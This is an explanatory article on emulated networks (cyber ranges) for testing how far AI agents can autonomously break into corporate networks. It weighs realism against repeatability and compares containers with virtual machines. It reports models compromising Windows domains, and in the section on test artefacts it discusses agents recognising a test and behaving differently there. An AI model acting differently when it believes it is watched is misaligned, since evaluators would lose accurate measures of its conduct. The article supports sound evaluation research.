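# Realism and reproducibility in emulated networks for testing AI hacking capability

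## Test networks for AI hacking, and why realism and repeatability conflict

A cyber range is an emulated network of several machines, built for people or software to attack or defend in a test or exercise. Ranges have long been used mostly to train security staff. More recently, AI evaluators have used them to measure how far an AI model can get on its own in breaking into an organisation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has a range called "The Last Ones" that imitates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack.

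Evaluators want a range to have fidelity, meaning that it closely matches a stated real network in the respects that matter to the test. They also want consistent results when they repeat the test. These aims conflict because real networks keep changing, and because people and programs inside them react to an intruder. The more of that behaviour a range includes, the harder it is to restore the range to its exact starting state and have the same events happen again.

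### Puzzles, simulations and ranges

An older way to test hacking skill is the capture-the-flag challenge. A designer hides a short string, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and a player scores by finding it. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's move towards ranges, Ghanem (2025) said these challenges are attractive because a program can grade the answer by comparing two strings. Ghanem also listed the drawbacks. Most challenges test skills on Linux servers only and consist of a handful of containers (isolated groups of processes that share their host's operating system kernel) on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other and a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Attacking a company involves a lot of dull exploration and many false leads. Challenge designers leave these out because they would bore human players, but much of the difference between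 people and AI models probably lies in these parts of an attack.

The same model can perform quite differently on the two kinds of test. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level flag challenges but finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

A pure simulation, by contrast, uses no real machines. A program keeps a table of hosts and a list of permitted actions, and works out the result of each action by rule. *CybORG++* (2024), which presents an enhanced version of a simulator for training cyber agents, includes such a table. It lists the host "User0" as a Windows machine with ports 21 and 22 open, which can be exploited by directory traversal and password guessing. Such simulations are fast, and with the same random seed and the same actions they give the same result every time. But the attacker can do only what the programmer thought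 of. User0 doesn't run an actual copy of Windows, so an agent can't find a new flaw in it. Defenders are limited in the same way. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) notes that the abstraction in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator, limits the fidelity of defensive responses.

A range instead emulates a network by running real operating systems and services on virtual hardware, so an attack works or fails for largely the same technical reasons as it would on a company's own servers. This makes it possible to test for attacks that nobody planned. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, even though it has no planted path (a route to compromise that the designers deliberately included). Researchers sometimes combine simulation and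 emulation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes work that trains defensive agents in simulation and then evaluates them in virtualised networks with the same configurations.

### The parts of a company network

A host is any machine on the network. Administrators group hosts into subnets and restrict traffic between them, so an intruder who reaches the public web server usually cannot reach the payroll database directly. A host connected to two subnets can serve as a bridge, or pivot. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight openly available ranges of this kind, each with 15 to 23 hosts and three to seven subnets. Of the 156 hosts, 43 lie on an attack path, and the other 113 are decoys that an agent has to recognise as dead ends.

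A foothold is an intruder's first stable access to a machine inside the network. The intruder then looks for credentials, such as passwords and keys, and uses them to reach other machines, which is called lateral movement. In one AgentCyberRange network, the planted attack path starts with a weak password on a website publishing system. It continues through a known flaw in a company wiki, where the agent can recover credentials for the code repository. The source code there exposes a backdoor in a file-sharing application.

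Companies that run Windows commonly manage their accounts with Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service. A server called a domain controller stores the users, computers and groups of one domain, checks passwords and issues the tickets that let users access other machines. One or more domains with a common directory structure form a forest. Anyone who controls the domain controller can take over almost every machine in the domain. The consultancy Booz Allen's report on AI attackers, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), names domain compromise as the typical final objective of an attack. Zero Energy has three forests, for corporate, management and research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started without any domain credentials and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's built-in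 administrator.

### One run from start to finish

An agent is an AI model working through a harness, the software that lets it run commands and read the results over many steps. Each copy of the range is called a build, and evaluators deploy it from a stored recipe or from disk images. A run is one attempt by one agent on one build. Evaluators using Inspect Cyber, an open-source package from AISI, write one configuration file for the evaluation and another for the infrastructure it needs.

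In AgentCyberRange, the toolchain deploys a build, waits until the targets are ready and starts a separate attack machine with common hacking tools. The agent receives a prompt with the addresses of the entry points, the rules and the places where it should leave proof of success. It then issues commands one at a time, reading the output of each before choosing the next, for at most 500 steps or two hours. After taking over a host, the agent writes a small marker file there. A marker in a directory open to ordinary users counts as basic access, and one in the root user's directory counts as full control. A verifier periodically checks the hosts for these files.

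When the agent stops or uses up its budget, the toolchain records how the run ended and cleans up. The record helps evaluators tell an agent failure from an infrastructure failure. If the infrastructure failed, they can declare the run void and leave it out of the score. Incomplete cleanup causes state leakage, where one run leaves behind something that can affect a later one. For example, a leftover marker file could earn the next agent credit for a host it never touched.

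Before testing any agent, evaluators can also check the range with a scripted solver, a fixed program that carries out a known attack. AISI's *Configuration Validation*, part of the Inspect Cyber documentation, recommends running a scripted solution through the normal scoring process and treating any score below perfect as a sign of possible misconfiguration.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

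A test is repeatable if the same team gets consistent results from the same setup. It is reproducible if a different team gets consistent results from that setup, and replicable if a different team does so with a setup it built itself. Some fields swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability", and computer science has used both conventions at different times, so it helps to check which one an author follows.

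Results can be consistent without being identical, because AI models make random choices. Differences in outcome caused by those choices are called model variance, while differences caused by the range and its infrastructure are called environment variance. Liu and colleagues saw a clear case of model variance when GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, attacked the same message-queue server in separate runs. In one run it tried a ready-made exploit from a standard toolkit and failed. In another it wrote its own exploit and took over the host. An evaluator who sees one success and one failure cannot tell from the scores alone which kind of variance caused the difference.

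### A three-host network, made more realistic

Suppose an evaluator builds a network with three hosts: a web server, an office workstation and a file server. The web server runs an old application with a known flaw. One of its configuration files contains a password for the workstation, and the workstation holds a key to the file server, where the agent must leave its marker. Nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so a scripted solver should succeed every time. Another team could rebuild the network from a page of instructions. Almost all the variance in scores will come from the model, but no real company has a network like this.

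The evaluator now adds a domain controller running Active Directory. This makes the network much more realistic, because a password stolen on one machine may now work on others, and the agent can attack the directory itself. Liu and colleagues list Windows domain attacks as a gap in AgentCyberRange's coverage. In *Improving Your Simple Windows Domain for Offensive Testing*, Palk (2026) found that even a small lab with one controller, a couple of servers and a couple of workstations was great for practising reconnaissance and basic directory attacks.

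The drawback is that the machines now depend on one another. Kerberos, the protocol behind Active Directory's tickets, by default rejects requests when two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes, so a correct password can fail on a workstation that has just resumed with last week's clock. Each member computer also has its own password with the domain, which it changes every 30 days by default. If the evaluator returns the workstation to an old snapshot (a saved state of its disk, and sometimes its memory) but doesn't reset the controller, the passwords stored on the two machines may no longer match. Resetting hosts one by one, which was fine in the original network, can therefore break the range.

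Scheduled jobs also make results harder to repeat. Suppose that every 30 minutes a backup program logs on to the workstation with an administrator's account and leaves usable credentials in memory for three minutes. Real networks are full of such routine activity, and patient intruders exploit it. An agent that looks once, at a random moment, has a 10% chance of finding the credentials, and one that looks at five independent random moments has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Two agents could therefore issue the same commands and get different scores. Speed can also affect the score, and an agent's speed depends partly on how busy the model provider's servers are, which has nothing to do with hacking skill. In AgentCyberRange, some hosts restart periodically to test whether the agent can keep its access.

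A patching service makes the network more realistic again, because organisations do close known holes. But a run in June then faces different software from a run in March, and the web server flaw that the planted path depends on may be patched in between. Evaluators can freeze the patches to make the test easier to repeat, but the range then resembles a real, up-to-date network less with every month. AISI in effect did this with Zero Energy; Zorz reports that its systems had a patch baseline from before September 2026. Evaluators also need to consider changes to the attack machine. AgentCyberRange lets the agent install extra tools from the internet during a run, so agents tested months apart may have different versions available even if every target is the same.

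The last addition is an active defender. AISI's early ranges had none, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. In some AgentCyberRange networks, an AI-run defender watches for repeated failed logins or noisy scans and responds. This tests stealth, which matters a great deal in a real intrusion, but it also adds a second source of random choices. If the defender locks an account in one run and overlooks the same activity in the next, the two runs become different tests from that point on.

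A defender with fixed rules would make tests easier to repeat, but it may be too easy to beat. When anti-virus software in AgentCyberRange deleted an agent's malicious file, agents could alter the file and quickly get back in. Real defenders also vary a lot, so one scripted defender cannot represent them all. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised attacks by the US cybersecurity agency on two organisations. The attackers reached domain-level compromise at both, but only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

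The additions also interact, so controlling each source of variation separately may not be enough. A restart after a patch clears the backup program's credentials from memory, and a defender may lock the account that the backup needs.

### How far a range can have both

Many of the features that make a network realistic, such as Windows machines, separate subnets, decoys and misleading documents, do little to reduce repeatability because they can stay the same from one run to the next. Parts that depend on time, on each other or on what the agent does are the main obstacle to repeatability. Ghanem's team ran virtual machines, which are complete emulated computers with their own operating system kernels, on dedicated servers. This gave the team close control over the network and a choice of operating systems. A carefully specified range of this kind can be both fairly realistic and fairly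 repeatable, though it can still lose some fidelity. In Zero Energy, AISI switched off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards credentials, because they did not work well with virtual machines running inside other virtual machines.

Evaluators can also accept some randomness and measure it. Results on the network with the backup job are still repeatable if the success rate over many runs stays about the same, even though single runs differ. But many runs take time and money. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429, so a hundred runs at those figures would take 4,260 hours and cost $42,900.

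How much realism a test can give up depends on the claim it is meant to support. A frozen, undefended range may be enough to compare two models, as long as both face the same range and it isn't trivial for either. Even then, a small number of runs can be misleading. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The newer version also solved a second range on which the earlier one had failed, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

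Claims about actual organisations require more realistic test networks. From the earlier Mythos Preview results, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. More runs on the same range would have strengthened the conclusion about weakly defended networks, but they could not have settled the question about well-defended ones because the range had no defenders.

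## Specifying and measuring how realistic a range is

Nobody can check whether a range is realistic until the evaluator names the real network it copies, the attacker whose behaviour the test is about, and the question the result should answer.

What a range needs depends on the kind of organization it represents, the access the attacker starts with, and what the test is meant to measure. A good copy of a dental practice's network provides little evidence about hospitals. If the attacker starts with a stolen password, the rules about who may log on to which machine probably matter more than the version of the web server. The range may not need simulated staff at all to test whether an agent can reach the domain controller, but it does need them to test whether the security team would notice, because an intruder hides among ordinary activity.

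A range can therefore have high fidelity for one test and low fidelity for another, and a single realism score would hide the difference.

### Seven dimensions of fidelity

Topology covers the hosts, subnets and rules for which machines can connect to which. The number of hosts is the easiest figure for range builders to advertise, but it isn't very informative by itself, because an intruder may cross a flat network of 200 machines more easily than a network of 20 with strict firewall rules.

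A range's specification needs to list the exact version and settings of each operating system and service. "Windows Server" is too vague, since two servers with the same product name can differ by a year of patches.

Identity and permissions cover accounts, groups and the rights each account has on each machine. These are hard to imitate because real permissions pile up over time. A technician who needed administrator rights for one weekend may still have them five years later. A script that creates all the accounts at once tends to produce a tidy directory in which only the planted path gives an attacker further access.

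Vulnerabilities include software flaws, weak settings and reused passwords. A range with a planted attack path always has a way through, whereas a real company's network may have dozens of paths or none that an outsider could find.

Defences include antivirus software, account lockouts, and people who read alerts and act on them. Data and user activity include documents, emails, logons and background traffic. An agent searching a real shared drive for passwords has to get through thousands of irrelevant files. Timing includes network delays, scheduled jobs and how quickly defenders respond.

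The dimensions overlap. For instance, a password in a spreadsheet belongs to both data and identity. It doesn't matter much where the evaluator records it, as long as the specification includes it.

### Frameworks that list and methods that measure

Most published frameworks help people describe or buy a range. One example is *Cyber Range Features Checklist & List of European Providers* (2025), which ECSO, a European cybersecurity industry body, wrote for organisations choosing a supplier. It extends an earlier checklist from NIST, the US standards agency. Its entry on realism has seven tick-boxes: two for traffic generation, one for simulated human behaviour, one for automated defence, and three for ways of extending the range's network across different kinds of link. A supplier could fairly tick the box for human behaviour even if its simulated employee only opened the same web page every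 ten minutes. Another part of the checklist has a box for automatically discovering a real network and partly rebuilding it in the range. That feature could greatly improve fidelity, but a tick wouldn't show how good the copy was.

Taxonomies have the same limitation. *Cyber Ranges and Security Testbeds* (Yamin, Katt and Gkioulos, 2019) reviews 100 papers and classifies ranges by their scenarios, monitoring, learning, management, teams and environment. This classification identifies the parts of a range but does not measure how closely they match those of a real company. The survey does show where builders have put their effort, with 57 table entries for monitoring tools and only four for tools that generate user behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Cyber Range Taxonomies* (2025) adds a dimension for the underlying technology and calls for systematic empirical validation.

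Training researchers often divide fidelity differently, into three kinds. A simulator has physical fidelity if it looks and feels like the real equipment, functional fidelity if it responds to the user's actions as the real equipment would, and psychological fidelity if it produces similar attention, stress and decisions. *Dynamic Cybersecurity Training Environments* likewise argues that a training platform needs more than accurate models of the network and its hosts. Functional fidelity matters most for an agent that works through a command line, because it never sees the equipment. The closest equivalent to psychological fidelity is whether the agent acts as it would in a real network. These categories help identify what a range leaves out, but they don't provide units or thresholds.

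Verification and validation come closest to measuring how realistic a range is. Verification checks that the range matches its specification, while validation checks that it behaves enough like the real network for the intended use. Only validation requires data from a real company, so a team that invents a "typical" firm can show that its range matches the design, but not that it resembles any real firm's network.

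Comparing two emulations does not fill this gap. Tarman, Rollins and colleagues reproduced an earlier emulation study with a different research group and testbed, and identified metrics for comparing the two sets of results. These metrics are valuable for reproducibility, but two emulations can produce matching results that both differ from those of a physical network, perhaps because the emulations share the same simplification.

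### Sandia's comparison of virtual and physical machines

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, directly compared virtual and physical testbeds. *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds* (Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, 2019) describes more than 10,000 experiments on three computer clusters, which produced over half a petabyte of data. The companion paper, *Virtually the Same* (Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, 2019), gives detailed results for a smaller set of experiments.

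In a deliberately simple task, one machine repeatedly requested the same web page from another for up to 90 seconds. The researchers varied the size of the page (500 bytes, 1 MB or 16 MB), the speed of the network and the type of virtual network card. One card, e1000, imitates a real Intel product and was the default in Sandia's software. The other, virtio, exists only for virtual machines and is built for speed. The team ran each configuration ten times.

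They measured the application (pages delivered per second), the operating system (the requests, or system calls, that programs make to the kernel) and the network (packets and delays). They counted two averages as similar if they differed by no more than 10%, and acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary. For the 1 MB page on a network running at one gigabit per second, the averages were:

| Measure | Physical | e1000 | virtio |
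|---|---|---|---|
| Pages per second | 112 | 113 | 113 |
| Read calls per page | 547 | 395 | 325 |
| Packets per page | 67.7 | 105.7 | 77.3 |
| Variation in delay (milliseconds) | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The virtual machines split the data into packets differently and used far fewer read calls, mainly because the network drivers handed different amounts of work to the network card. These differences don't appear in the first row or in the number of bytes sent per page, which matched across the three set-ups.

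The virtual setup reproduced the order of events inside the software more closely. The researchers graphed which system call followed which, with a probability on each link. The client's graphs had the same structure and almost the same probabilities in the physical and virtual setups, but the server's graphs differed on up to 22% of their links.

The choice of virtual network card sometimes affected performance more than the choice between virtual and physical machines. With the 500-byte page, virtio delivered about 6% fewer pages per second than the physical machines, while e1000 delivered less than half as many. Some e1000 connections also froze for multiples of 13 seconds, which Crussell and colleagues traced to the driver locking up and resetting. An evaluator who kept e1000, the default card, could easily have blamed an agent for failures caused by these freezes.

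The comparison has some weaknesses. The physical tests ran on older servers than the virtual ones, so the differences are not purely due to virtualisation. The team also recorded packets on the machine itself in the physical tests but outside the virtual machine in the virtual ones. Experiments ran 5–13% faster without recording. Each client and server had dedicated hardware, whereas machines in most ranges share it. In early tests with up to 80 client–server pairs sharing hardware, performance fell sooner than the team expected.

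These results give some support for using virtual machines to test attacks that depend on software logic, such as stealing a password from a configuration file. They give much less support for using them to test defences that inspect packets or attacks that depend on precise timing. Crussell and colleagues did not test Windows domains or any attacks, so even the conclusion about software logic is an extrapolation from one web server.

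### How synthetic traffic misled the DARPA evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran large tests of intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack. DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for the tests. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a testbed with traffic like that of a government site with hundreds of users. The team launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types into this traffic. Systems from eight organisations searched the recorded traffic and logs for the attacks, and the evaluators counted detections and false alarms.

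Lincoln generated the traffic artificially because real traffic contains private messages and passwords. This also made the test easy to share and repeat, since every participant could analyse the same recording. But nobody had shown that a detector would behave the same way on real traffic.

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, made this criticism mainly of the 1998 evaluation. Lincoln had described the traffic as similar to that of Air Force bases, but the published evidence covered little more than the wording of emails and how often people used certain programs. It didn't cover how many false alarms the traffic would cause, which mattered most. McHugh also estimated the data rate on four days at between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. The simulated network was flat, and most attacks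 hit a few machines, so a participant could have improved its score by ignoring the others.

McHugh did not show that these problems had changed the results, but argued that experimenters who use an artificial environment have to show that it did not affect the outcome, for example with a pilot study.

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) showed that the artificial traffic could produce misleading scores. Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It looked at one byte in the first packet of each incoming connection and raised an alarm at any value it had not seen during training. The best version, which used the third byte of the sender's internet address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the original evaluation had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks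 they were designed to detect, with a limit of 100 false alarms.

Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server. The same detector caught nothing.

It had worked because the synthetic traffic was too regular. Only 29 outside addresses connected to the simulated site in the attack-free weeks, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. The university server received connections from 24,924 addresses. Real traffic also contained misspelled web headers and damaged packets, while the synthetic traffic had almost none of these errors. One field in each packet, which counts down as the packet passes through routers, was often lower by one in attacks than in normal traffic, probably because Lincoln generated the two on different physical machines.

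More serious detectors had benefited as well. One that learns rules about normal connections fell from 87 detections to 30 once real traffic was mixed in. Mahoney and Chan judged 56% of the original detections legitimate, meaning that the feature that set off the alarm was related to the attack, compared with 83% on mixed traffic. Their criteria were partly subjective, and the real traffic came from one server a few years later, so the exact percentages may not hold for other networks. The collapse of the one-byte detector doesn't depend on those judgements, though, and is strong evidence that the benchmark rewarded systems for recognising the testbed.

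The same thing could happen in a range with an automated defender. If the simulated employees never mistype a password, a defender that treats every failed logon as an attack will look excellent, even though it would raise false alarms all day in a real office.

### Artefacts that could reveal a test to an agent

An attacking agent may also be able to tell that it is in a range. Possible clues include accounts all created on the same afternoon, empty mailboxes, machines named after their role in the exercise, and a shared drive whose only interesting file contains a password. The task prompt may reveal the test before the agent runs any commands, for instance through an instruction to leave marker files. Virtual hardware is a weaker clue, since many companies run their own servers as virtual machines.

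Recognizing that the network is a test could affect an agent's result in at least two ways. An agent that has learned how puzzle designers think might go straight to the one odd file and get through the network faster than it would a real one. It might also take more risks, or hold back, because it treats the situation as an exercise, and the score would then partly measure how the agent behaves in tests.

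Evaluators can borrow Mahoney and Chan's method to look for such clues. They could train a simple classifier on details that should not matter, such as file dates or the spacing of logons, and see whether it can distinguish the range from a real network. If it can, a capable agent may be able to as well. If it can't, that is only weak reassurance, because the agent may notice something the classifier was not trained on. It is also worth reading the agent's transcripts for remarks about being in a test, although an agent can recognise a test without writing that down.

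### A specification for a 20-host company

Suppose an evaluator wants to copy the network of a small accountancy firm with 13 workstations and seven servers. The attacker is an outsider who gained access to one employee's workstation by tricking the employee into running a program. The evaluator wants to know whether an agent can go from there to controlling the Windows domain within 24 hours, with the firm's antivirus running but nobody watching the alerts. The firm has agreed to share its settings and a month of logs, and to let the evaluator run some harmless checks. All figures below are invented.

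| Dimension | What the firm has | Check and condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Three subnets, with 13 workstations, six internal servers and one public web server | Scan every host from each subnet. The same ports must be open as at the firm. |
| Operating systems and services | 18 Windows hosts and two Linux servers | Compare versions, patches and settings. All 20 hosts must match the firm's inventory. |
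| Identity and permissions | 31 accounts, two of them domain administrators, and one local administrator password that works on four workstations | Export all group memberships and rights, and try the shared password on every workstation. There must be no missing or extra access. |
| Vulnerabilities | 26 known flaws, and one route to the domain controller from a past security test | Run the firm's vulnerability scanner and a scripted solver. The scanner must list the same flaws, and the solver must complete the route. |
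| Defences | Antivirus, and a lockout after ten wrong passwords | Carry out 20 harmless test actions in both networks. The range must block exactly the ones that the firm's network blocks. |
| Data and user activity | 60,000 shared files, nine of which contain passwords, and about 40 staff logons a day | Count all three. Files and logons must be within 20% of the firm's figures, and exactly nine files must contain working passwords. |
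| Timing | A backup at 1 a.m. that leaves an administrator's credentials in memory for 12 minutes | Watch three nights. The backup must start within a minute of 1 a.m., and the credentials must last 11 to 13 minutes. |

The thresholds, like Sandia's 10%, are a matter of judgement. They should be strictest where a small difference could open or close a route for the attacker. For example, one more file containing a working password could matter, while a thousand extra files with nothing useful in them will probably make little difference.

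The table leaves out packet sizes because this attacker relies mostly on passwords and permissions, and nobody is watching the traffic. To test whether a network monitor would catch the agent, the evaluator would also need to compare packets and background traffic. The DARPA case suggests doing this before trusting any detection rate.

Averaging the seven results would be a mistake, because six passes do not make up for antivirus software that fails to start. AISI's Zero Energy range runs without some Windows protections, so it would fail the defences check as a copy of a company that uses them. An evaluator whose range fails this way can limit the claim to companies without those protections, or find a way to run the machines with the protections working.

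## Choosing containers or full virtual machines

Once the specification is written, the evaluator has to decide whether each emulated host will be a container or a virtual machine. Containers use few resources and start quickly. Virtual machines can copy almost any ordinary computer, but they need more memory. The choice also affects fidelity, because everything below a container's programs, including the kernel, comes from the machine running the container.

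### What each one emulates and shares

*Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) explains that on a Linux server, KVM lets a virtual machine use the processor's built-in support for virtualisation, QEMU supplies the virtual hardware, and libvirt manages the configuration, storage and networks. Software of this kind is called a hypervisor. A virtual machine starts like a physical one. Its virtual firmware finds a disk and loads the machine's own kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. The kernel then loads drivers for the virtual disk and network card and starts the services.

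A container skips nearly all of a virtual machine's boot process because the host's kernel is already running. The container software unpacks a set of files and starts a program with a restricted view of the system, limited to its own processes, files and network addresses. The container has no firmware or kernel of its own and uses the host's drivers.

Containers share part of their networking with the host. A virtual machine has its own network stack, the code that turns data into packets and back, and its packets leave through a virtual switch on the host. A Linux container has its own addresses, routes and firewall rules, but the host's kernel processes packets for all the containers. Windows containers are less separate because they share the host's firewall, according to Microsoft's *Containers vs. virtual machines*.

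### What containers leave out

The biggest limitation of containers is their support for Windows. A Linux host can't run Windows containers, because Windows programs need a Windows kernel. A Windows host can, but the containers normally have to match its version of Windows, so an old server and a new one can't easily run on the same host.

A Windows container also can't join a domain. Kubernetes' *KEP-689*, a design proposal for Windows containers, explains that joining a domain lets a computer use Kerberos and the older logon protocol NTLM. As a workaround, Microsoft lets the container run under a service account and retrieve that account's credentials from Active Directory. This is fine for a web application that needs to read a company database, but it is a poor substitute in an attack test because the container has no computer account of its own to attack and no employees log on to it.

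The open-source program Samba can act as a domain controller on Linux and can run in a container. An agent could try some directory attacks on it, but any new flaw it found would be in Samba's code rather than Microsoft's. The agent also couldn't steal passwords from Windows memory, because the network would have no Windows machines.

Containers also can't reproduce a kernel flaw unless the host has it, because they share the host's kernel. A container made from a 2015 copy of Ubuntu has programs from 2015 but not the kernel. If the specification requires a file server with Dirty COW, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control and that developers fixed in 2016, a container on an up-to-date host won't have it. The evaluator could install an old kernel on the host, but then every container there would have the flaw, and an agent that exploited it would be attacking the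 host itself.

Commercial endpoint security products, which monitor individual machines for malicious activity, often rely on kernel drivers that programs in a container normally can't load. For instance, the small enterprise sandbox in *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025) runs in containers and disallows loading kernel modules. Containers can still run simpler defenses as ordinary programs. In one of the AgentCyberRange networks, a background program quarantines suspicious files, monitors processes and outgoing connections, and stops malicious activity. Testing against such a program shows whether an agent can cope with interference, but not whether it can evade a particular commercial product.

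The same sandbox can't reboot, and it has no systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems. On a real server, an intruder might add a systemd service to keep access after a restart. Restarting a container only stops its programs and starts the main one again. Liu and colleagues built their ranges from Docker containers, so their periodic restarts probably test whether an agent can restore its tunnel into the network rather than whether it can tamper with the boot process.

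Containers also share memory and disk space unless the evaluator sets limits. Nakata and Otsuka (2020) tested the effects of exhausting both in *Evaluation of Vulnerability Reproducibility in Container-Based Cyber Range*. The whole host slowed down when a container used up the physical memory, and everything stopped when one filled the disk. With virtual machines, only the machine under attack was affected. An agent that fills a disk in an all-container range could spoil other runs on the same server.

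### What containers offer in return

Containers start quickly. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing technologies* gives a figure of 10–50 milliseconds but reports no measurement to support it. That figure excludes the application inside the container, which may need a minute to respond if it is large. Virtual machines can avoid a full boot by restoring a saved state. The platform described in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests AI agents by attacking them, restores a Windows 11 machine, including its memory and running programs, in about 30 seconds.

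Published figures for how much memory containers save vary widely. Nakata and Otsuka (2020) found that containers used less than a tenth of the memory, processor time and storage of virtual machines. In *CyExec*, Nakata and Otsuka (2021) reported that containers used a third of the memory, a quarter of the processor load and a tenth of the storage of tools that generate whole scenarios from virtual machines.

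The memory a container saves probably depends on the software it runs. A container avoids the memory that a second operating system needs, which is most of the total for a small web server but very little for a database that needs 8 GB either way. *GoibhniUWE* (Mills, White and Legg, 2024) describes a container range that averaged less than 4.5 GB of memory, even under attack. The paper contrasts it with DetectionLab, a discontinued set of four virtual machines that needed at least 16 GB of memory and 55 GB of disk space. This comparison is rough because the two ranges run different software.

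Containers are also easier to copy exactly. Each container image has a digest, a short code calculated from its contents, and an evaluator who requests an image by its digest gets the same files every time. But the digest doesn't cover the host's kernel, so two teams using identical images can still get different results from an attack that depends on the kernel.

Containers use little memory and start quickly, which makes it easy to run many copies at once, and they seem to lose little fidelity for ordinary Linux services. In their 2020 study, Nakata and Otsuka ran two deliberately vulnerable practice systems, each as a virtual machine and as a container made from the same files. They scanned both versions with four tools and tried 21 ready-made attacks. All 21 attacks worked in both versions, and 99.3% of the results matched overall.

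The researchers calculated the 99.3% figure after fixing containers in which some flaws were missing at first, because services hadn't started or had the wrong settings. They also said that container ranges should leave out kernel flaws, so the figure doesn't apply to those. The result is good evidence for using a container as a Linux web server, provided someone checks that all the services are running. The test covered only Linux systems, so it provides no evidence about Windows domains.

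### Why AISI chose virtual machines

AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect, already worked well with flat networks of containers. The institute could have extended these with Kubernetes, which runs containers across many servers, and Cilium, a networking add-on that can restrict which containers communicate. Ghanem explained that this would only have approximated firewalls and separate subnets. Running non-Linux systems and monitoring the network realistically would still have been difficult. The team instead installed a hypervisor on powerful physical servers and ran the range's virtual machines inside it, which also let them use unpatched commercial software fairly safely. They were exploring Proxmox, which manages virtual machines on a server, and Vagrant, which creates them from a written configuration.

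Ghanem gave no measurements, so this is an engineering judgement. The point about operating systems is the strongest, because Kubernetes supports Windows containers but not as members of a domain. The point about firewalls is weaker, because many tests only need to block certain connections, which Cilium can do. KubeVirt, an add-on that runs virtual machines under Kubernetes, is a compromise that Ghanem didn't discuss.

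Other teams that need Windows networks have also used virtual machines. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's range, Crate, builds networks of virtual machines from a written description. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes Crate's scripts, which set up the Windows domain, create users from lists of names and install software. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested agents on a 15-machine network with Linux, Windows and FreeBSD hosts. FreeBSD has its own kernel, so a Linux container can't replace a FreeBSD host either.

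Virtual machines also have drawbacks. *CTF as a Service* (2026) notes that platforms like KYPO, a university range built on virtual machines, need considerable hardware and specialist skills. Virtual machines don't guarantee fidelity either, as AISI found with the Windows protections it switched off in Zero Energy.

AISI still uses containers for other work. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, offers three options:

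- Docker Compose runs several containers together and is the easiest way to start.
- Kubernetes suits more complex environments, and can start and stop containers as demand changes.
- Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

AISI has since added a plugin for virtual machines rented from Amazon. Inspect stays outside the test environment and sends the agent's commands into it, so an evaluator can move a test from containers to virtual machines without rebuilding the agent.

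The toolkit recommends Proxmox for its isolation, which helps keep an agent away from the evaluator's own systems, whereas Ghanem's reasons were mostly about realism. Virtual machines generally isolate an agent better than containers do, so a high-risk test may need them even if containers would be realistic enough.

### MicroVMs, user-space kernels and mixed ranges

A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices, so it starts faster than a full one. It has its own kernel, so each Linux target could in principle run a different kernel version, including a vulnerable one. MicroVMs are a poor fit for office workstations, which need a full set of devices.

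Many current microVM products are sandboxes for coding agents, and their defaults don't suit a range. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that Docker Sandboxes, for example, block ICMP, the protocol behind "ping". They also block outgoing UDP traffic by default and allow other connections only if a rule permits them. If every target sat in its own sandbox, an agent's network scans would give misleading results. Putting a whole container range inside one sandbox would probably work better. This is possible because each sandbox has its own copy of Docker's container service, according to a University of Cambridge guide.

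Some of these products also keep changes after a restart. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, describes this as a convenience. It helps programmers, but in a range it would cause state leakage.

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles a container's requests in place of the host's kernel. Google's gVisor is the best-known example. This design improves isolation but makes kernel attacks even less realistic, because the target has neither the real company's kernel nor a normal Linux one. On Windows, Microsoft's Hyper-V isolation instead puts each container in a small virtual machine. Microsoft's *Define Windows Server and Hyper-V containers and isolation modes* explains that such a container has its own Windows kernel. This lets the host run older versions of Windows in containers, but a container still can't join a domain.

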